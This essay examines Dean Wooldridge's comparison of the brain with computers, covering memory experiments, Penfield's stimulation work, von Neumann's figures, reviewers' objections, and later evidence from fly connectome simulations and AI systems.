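If a memory were a pattern of impulses circulating in the brain, stopping the impulses should erase it. In 1949 Carl Duncan tested a version of this idea by training rats once a day to avoid a shock to the feet and passing a convulsive current through their brains after each trial. Rats that received the current within a minute learned poorly, but those that received it an hour or more later learned as well as rats that never received it. A new memory therefore seems to begin in a fragile form and become stable. In the mid-1950s Radoslav Andjus and colleagues cooled trained rats almost to freezing, far below the temperature at which the brain's electrical activity stops. The rats still remembered their task after rewarming, so the lasting form must be a change in the brain's structure or chemistry.

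Nobody in 1963 knew what the change was. At Kansas State University's *Symposium on the Role of Macromolecules in Complex Behavior* the next year, researchers considered whether it was a change in molecules. Most researchers now look for it in the synapses and the groups of neurons they connect. In 2012 Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT labelled the neurons that were active while mice learned to fear one box. When the group used light to activate those neurons while the mice were in a different, harmless box, the mice froze. This is much better evidence than Penfield's for a physical basis of memory, because the experimenters knew what the animals had experienced and which cells had taken part.

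Wooldridge divided learning between two chapters, "Automatic Learning" and "Higher Learning". The titles suggest a distinction, common at the time, between conditioning, which builds up a response by repetition, and learning that draws on understanding or a general rule. In 1961, Robert Doty and Corneliu Giurgea reported conditioning produced by stimulating the brain directly, without a bell, food or any other outside signal. They repeatedly paired stimulation of one cortical area with stimulation of a point in the motor cortex that made an animal lift its leg. In time, stimulating the first area alone made the leg rise.

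Harry Harlow's monkeys are a good example of the higher kind of learning. Harlow gave them more than 300 problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which always hid food. On the early problems their second choice was little better than chance, but by the end it was right about 97 percent of the time. If each reward strengthened a habit by closing a fifth of the gap between the present chance of success and certainty, a monkey starting at 50 percent would reach 60 percent after one reward and need 13 to reach 97. Harlow's experienced monkeys needed only one try, so they must have carried over a rule from earlier problems: keep the object if it had food under it, and otherwise switch. A machine could follow this simple rule, so higher learning of this sort is compatible with Wooldridge's view.

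Henry Molaison, who could not form new conscious memories after brain surgery, showed that the brain physically separates some kinds of learning. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported teaching him to trace a star that he could see only in a mirror. He made fewer errors over three days, yet each day he had no memory of doing it before. This split does not exactly match Wooldridge's two titles, since tracing a star is more than a conditioned reflex. More than a decade later, Olds still called the brain "an educatable machine" in *The Creation of Learning and Memory*, and admitted that nobody understood either the machine or its programs.

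### From stimulation to physicalism

Penfield made a woman hear her son by applying an electric current to her brain. This shows that a change in electrical activity can cause a change in experience when the rest of the brain is working normally. Wooldridge comes close to saying in the title of his sixth chapter that such an experience is only electrical activity, but the experiment does not show this, because a cause and its effect can be different things.

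Dualists, who believe that the mind is distinct from the brain, expect this result too. Descartes, for example, argued in 1641 that a disturbance anywhere along a nerve could make the mind feel pain in the foot, because the mind receives only what reaches the brain. The evidence therefore does little to favour physicalism over dualism. Someone who thinks the two views equally likely, and thinks Penfield's result was certain under physicalism and 95 percent likely under dualism, should raise their confidence in physicalism from 50 percent to only about 51.

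Penfield became a dualist. In *The Mystery of the Mind* (1975) he pointed out that his electrode had never made a patient decide or believe anything. When it moved a patient's hand, the patient said that Penfield had done it. The man with the butterfly also knew what he wanted to say while his speech area wasn't working. This looked to Penfield like a mind trying to use a brain mechanism and finding that it didn't work.

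A physicalist can answer that the electrode disturbed only a small part of the man's brain, while the rest recognised the butterfly and noticed that the word was missing. The lack of decisions is also weak evidence, because a decision may need a pattern across many regions that a single electrode cannot produce. Later surgeons have come closer to producing a decision. In 2009 Michel Desmurget and colleagues stimulated the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, and patients felt a strong wish to move. With more current, some believed that they had moved, although their muscles had stayed still. Scientific American's *Electrodes That Stimulate the Brain Reveal the Roots of Conscious Experience* describes an experience of heading towards a storm and asking oneself how to get over the hill in the way.

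The split brain is harder for a dualist to explain. Descartes held that the mind, unlike the body, has no parts, so cutting a bundle of fibres should not divide it. Yet later patients of Sperry's could use the left hand to find an object whose picture only the right hemisphere had seen, while saying that they had seen nothing. John Eccles, a physiologist who studied the synapse and was also a dualist, replied that the conscious self deals directly only with the speaking hemisphere. His reply is consistent, but it means that the other hemisphere can recognise a picture and search for the matching object without the self's direct help, which leaves less for a separate mind to do.

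The word "electrical" is also a problem for the physicalist. Andjus's rats kept their memories without electrical activity, and synapses work largely by chemistry, so it is more defensible to say that experience depends on the brain's physical activity and structure. Wooldridge returned to the question of whether experience is anything more than these in *Mechanical Man* (1968), where he wrote that physics could broaden its definition to include the conscious experiences of higher animals. This would make experience physical, but it also implies that the physics of his day had left it out.

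## The comparison with computers and how it was received

Wooldridge's last chapter, "Computers and the Brain", took up a comparison that was already twenty years old. In a 1943 paper, the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts showed that a network of simplified neurons can carry out logical operations. Their neuron counts the impulses that reach it in one time step and fires if the count reaches a threshold. With two inputs and a threshold of 2, it fires only if both inputs are active, which is AND. With a threshold of 1, it fires if either is active, which is OR. A neuron that fires unless an inhibiting input is active performs NOT. Engineers can build all of a computer's arithmetic from these three operations, so a large enough network of such neurons could do the same arithmetic. The historian Tara Abraham notes that the paper was significant for the later work of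 the mathematician John von Neumann.

In *The Brain Computing Machine* (1949), McCulloch described the brain to electrical engineers as a digital computer made of ten billion relays, or electrically operated switches. He said it also had predictive filters, which let a person reach for the place where a moving object is about to be. He explained brain disorders as an engineer would explain faults in a machine, by damaged parts, wrong voltages and unwanted oscillations. According to Time's *The Thinking Machine*, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, believed the brain resembles a computing machine, while McCulloch said it is one. Frank George used the stronger claim as a book title, *The Brain As A Computer* (1962), a year before Wooldridge's more mildly worded comparison.

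### Von Neumann's figures

Von Neumann compared brains and computers numerically in *The Computer and the Brain*, which Yale University Press published in 1958, a year after his death. The figures in the table are his, not Wooldridge's.

| | Human nervous system | Computer of the 1950s |
|---|---|---|
| Active parts | about 10 billion neurons | 3,000 to 30,000 tubes or transistors |
| Time for one part to respond and recover | about a hundredth of a second | a millionth of a second or less |
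| Power used by each part | about a billionth of a watt | 5 to 10 watts (tube), 0.1 watt (transistor) |
| Precision | 2 or 3 decimal digits | 10 to 12 decimal digits |
| Memory | up to 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits | 100,000 to 1 million bits |

A computer's parts are much faster than the brain's, but the brain has far more parts. Halacy (1962) told general readers in *Computers* that a computer did 3 million operations while they read one sentence. If the sentence takes three seconds to read and each neuron fires ten times a second on average, one neuron fires 30 times, so the computer is 100,000 times as fast. But ten billion neurons together fire 300 billion times, or 100,000 times for every computer operation.

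The size of the brain's lead depends on what counts as an operation. If one addition in the computer takes a thousand switchings, and each switching counts, the lead shrinks from a factor of 100,000 to 100. If instead each impulse reaches a thousand synapses, and each effect at a synapse counts, the lead grows to 100 million. Claims that a machine has or hasn't "matched the brain" in raw power usually depend on which operations are counted.

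Von Neumann was more interested in how the work is organised. A computer of his day did a few things at a time in a very long sequence, which requires high precision because errors build up. If each step is off by 1 percent in a random direction, the result is typically off by about 10 percent after 100 steps, and after 10,000 steps the error is about as large as the result. A nervous system with two or three digits of precision therefore can't rely on long chains of arithmetic. It is also too slow for them. If each step takes a hundredth of a second, a person who recognises a face in half a second has used at most about 50 steps, so the brain must do a great deal at every step.

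Neurons were less like digital computer parts than they first appeared. Time's *In Man's Image* explained that electron tubes give a "yes or no" answer, roughly as neurons do. The McCulloch-Pitts neuron is digital in this sense, but it leaves out a real neuron's analog voltage and firing-rate code. *Introduction to Volume I*, written for McCulloch's collected works, calls the theory "certainly wrong", but wrong in the way Bohr's model of the atom was, because it contained the seeds of a better theory.

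Reliability was another difference. One bad tube could ruin a calculation, whereas people lose neurons throughout life without noticing. In 1956 von Neumann showed how to get reliable results from unreliable parts. If three parts that are each wrong 1 percent of the time do the same job and the majority decides, the answer is wrong only when at least two of them are wrong at once, which has a chance of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. The scheme triples the number of parts and needs a reliable way of counting the votes, but an organ with ten billion neurons has room for more spare parts than a machine with 30,000 tubes.

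A computer stores each item at a numbered address. In *Machines That Think and Want*, McCulloch pointed out that a computer must find the right array of marks before it can turn them back into signals. In a young brain, he wrote, use leaves a trace, so the paths that led to success become ingrained. This is closer to the modern idea that memory lies in changed synapses than the other comparison of the time, which likened memory to the impulses that some computers kept circulating round a closed circuit. Experiments in which rats kept their memories after being cooled nearly to freezing had ruled out circulating impulses as the form lasting memory takes.

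Nobody knew how much the brain could store. Von Neumann calculated his total by assuming that ten billion neurons each take in 14 bits a second for 60 years and that the brain forgets nothing. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated from memory tests that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime. Von Neumann's figure is about 280 billion times larger and is best read as an upper limit.

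By 1963 learning no longer clearly separated brains from machines. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM reported a checkers program that adjusted the weight it gave to features of the board and came to play better than he did. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron learned to classify patterns by changing the strength of its connections, which is closer to what synapses do than Samuel's method was. Researchers at University College London were building a machine with about 4,000 tubes, each representing a neuron, to test theories of how the brain learns.

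### The argument from switching networks

Scully and Cohen write that Wooldridge "laid groundwork" in the 1963 book for seeing brain activity as data processing. He also remarked that most breakthroughs in understanding intelligence had come from computer science, not medical research. This is a bold claim given how heavily his earlier chapters depended on physiology, but it makes more sense if he meant reasoning in particular, which programs could already imitate but physiologists could not explain using electrodes.

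He stated the full argument in *Mechanical Man* (1968). Its steps are roughly these:

1. Neurons act as switching elements, parts whose output turns on or off according to their inputs.
2. Machines built of switching elements do intelligent work, such as playing checkers.
3. Intelligence therefore needs only a physical switching network, in a brain as in a computer.

In *Scientific bases for understanding being*, a 1968 review in *Physics Today*, Brown quotes Wooldridge's claim that all intelligence comes from the "symbol-manipulating capabilities of complex switching networks". From this, Wooldridge concluded that the ordinary laws of physics can account for intelligent behaviour.

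Wooldridge's conclusion goes further than his premises. Computers in 1968 did some intelligent work, but he drew a conclusion about all intelligent work. Neurons act as switches, but they may also do other things that matter to thought. He needed to add that a computer could in principle handle the remaining tasks, such as conversation, and that whatever else neurons do either doesn't matter to intelligence or can also be computed.

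In his essay on automata, von Neumann took McCulloch and Pitts to have shown that a finite network can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Their result does not show how to build the network, however, and von Neumann doubted that such a description always exists in a useful form. People see at once that two very different drawings are both triangles, and the shortest full account of how they do it might be a wiring diagram of the visual brain.

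History is another reason for caution about the comparison. In his history of brain science, Matthew Cobb describes how scientists in each period took their ideas of the brain from the technology around them, according to Why Evolution Is True's *An extract from Matthew's new book* (2020). Wooldridge, who had spent his career on computers and missiles, fits this pattern. The computer has a better claim to resemble the brain than earlier candidates such as clocks and telephone exchanges, because it can simulate any of them. But this generality also makes the comparison less informative, since a computer can simulate things that are not computers, such as thunderstorms.

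In the last third of *Mechanical Man*, Wooldridge discussed consciousness, free will and social attitudes, and concluded that "man is a machine". Brown found this part "considerably more speculative". It includes the ideas of using a disembodied human brain as a component in an industrial computer, and of storing a person's memories, emotions and goals on IBM cards to recreate the person elsewhere. A punched card can hold 960 bits. Landauer's billion bits would fit on about a million cards, in a stack less than 200 metres high. Von Neumann's total would need a stack about 350 times the distance from the earth to the sun.

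### Reviews and the award

In a review published in October 1963, G. D. McCann praised *The Machinery of the Brain* as a remarkably comprehensive summary, readable for non-specialists and a valuable reference for research libraries serving engineers, biologists and psychologists. As a professor of electrical engineering, McCann was well qualified to judge the engineering, but he worked at Caltech, Wooldridge's own institution. His praise is weak evidence of how brain researchers received the book.

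The award for science writing is hard to connect with the book. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave it with money from Westinghouse. Scully and Cohen date Wooldridge's award to 1963, while Brown has him winning in both 1964 and 1965. Scully and Cohen say he chaired a study committee of the National Institutes of Health in those two years, so Brown may have confused the committee's dates with the award's. None of them names the winning work. The prize was for writing in newspapers and magazines, so if 1963 is right, the most likely winner is Wooldridge's *Harper's* article on memory.

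Stenbit reports that postgraduate courses widely used two of Wooldridge's books on the brain, but does not name them. In 1974 a psychology reader called *Valence and Vision* included his essay *How the Machine Called the Brain Feels and Thinks*. His research later moved towards the chemistry of the neuron. In 1980, at 67, he published a model of how synapses could store memories, and in 1984 he published one of how the nerve membrane conducts.

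### Objections to *Mechanical Man*

The most detailed criticism concerns Wooldridge's 1968 book. Morrison and Geisler (1970), in *Book Reviews for December 1970*, each reviewed it for a journal of Christian scientists. I. T. Morrison, a chemist, enjoyed the writing but thought that Wooldridge's case was "much stronger than his data warrant". In support, he cited John Keosian's remark in *Science* about explanations that rest on "premise built on premise". Keosian was discussing an earlier book, almost certainly *The Machinery of Life*, since the volume of *Science* that Morrison cites dates from spring 1966. McCann's review of that book appeared in April 1966.

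Morrison also used an argument from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that the principles by which a thing operates can never be derived from the laws governing its parts. Polanyi was partly right, since the laws of electricity alone don't determine whether a computer is playing checkers or doing a payroll, which also depends on its wiring and program. But the computer breaks no physical law while it plays. Polanyi's point applies to machines as much as to people, so it can't show that people are more than machines.

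C. Daniel Geisler worked in both electrical engineering and neurophysiology at the University of Wisconsin. He agreed that almost all brain scientists treated the brains of experimental animals as if they were computers, and he called Wooldridge's general approach "natural and plausible". But he denied that there was a "family resemblance" between brains and modern digital computers.

Geisler argued that brains and computers have fundamentally different building blocks. Wooldridge could have answered that relays, tubes and transistors also differ greatly from one another, but machines made from any of them can run the same program, because all that matters for the program is how each part's output depends on its inputs. This reply works only if something made of switches can reproduce what a neuron does, and later research suggests that one switch is far too few. In 2021 David Beniaguev,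 Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from a rat's cortex. They needed networks five to eight layers deep to predict its impulses to the millisecond. A neuron may therefore be more like a small computer than a switch, which would weaken Wooldridge's first premise as he stated it, but not the idea that switches can reproduce what a neuron does.

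Geisler's second contrast was that many brain functions are best described by probabilities, while a digital computer is completely deterministic. But a programmer can easily give a computer random numbers. Claude Shannon and three colleagues had proved in 1956 that a machine that tosses coins can compute only the functions that an ordinary machine can, as long as the odds of the coin are computable. Chance may make a brain faster or more robust without giving it abilities that a computer lacks.

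He was right that researchers in 1970 could not compare the two kinds of memory, because they hardly understood the brain's. That was a good reason to reject a claim that the two are alike. But the argument from switching networks requires only that the brain stores memories physically and that a switching network can do the same work by some means. Research on synapses has since supported the first of these claims.

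Geisler's last objection drew on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unprovable. Some writers concluded that the human mind cannot be a machine, because a mathematician can see that the statement is true although the rules cannot prove it. But the mathematician knows this only if the rules are consistent, and a machine can also prove that the statement is true if they are. To claim an advantage over machines, people would have to know that the rules behind their own thinking are consistent, and their many mistakes give some reason to doubt that they are.

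### Insect brains and artificial intelligence

Geisler expected scientists to soon be able to model the "tiny brains of simple invertebrates" completely, but considered vertebrate brains "entirely out of sight". Modeling the invertebrate brains took much longer than he thought. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of the whole brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million synapses. In 2025 another team released a diagram of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings.

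In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues used the FlyWire diagram to simulate the fly's brain on a computer. Each model neuron follows much the same rule as the example neuron that fires when ten exciting impulses arrive together. When the researchers activated the simulated cells that taste sugar, activity spread through the network to the motor neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. They then tested predictions about the cells in between on living flies, and most were correct. This strongly supports Wooldridge's engineering approach, since the wiring and a very simple rule were enough to explain part of a real animal's behaviour.

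The simulation was still far from a complete fly. Its neurons all followed the same rule and stayed silent until something stimulated them. It also left out learning, hunger and the chemicals that change how whole circuits respond. Since 1986, researchers have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, but that alone did not give them a working simulation of the worm. A map of a digger wasp's brain would let researchers look for the subroutine Wooldridge described, but they would also have to know how her cells change as she hunts and inspects her burrow.

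Artificial intelligence bears more on Wooldridge's second premise, that machines built of switching elements do intelligent work. In 1968 he could point to programs that played checkers and found simple proofs. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, and in 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These systems run on digital chips, so the objection that switching networks can manage only narrow or trivial parts of intelligent work is now much weaker.

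The same results are much weaker evidence about how the brain works. One program can add the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, while another multiplies 50 by 101. Both print 5,050, so we can't tell from the answer which method produced it. AI also succeeded mainly through systems that adjust billions of numerical connection strengths, as Rosenblatt's perceptron did on a tiny scale, rather than through the hand-written symbolic rules that Wooldridge's phrase "symbol-manipulating" suggests. The digital chips merely calculate the results.

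They also learn from far more material than a person does. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A child who hears 10 million words a year has heard 100 million by the age of ten, about 150,000 times less.
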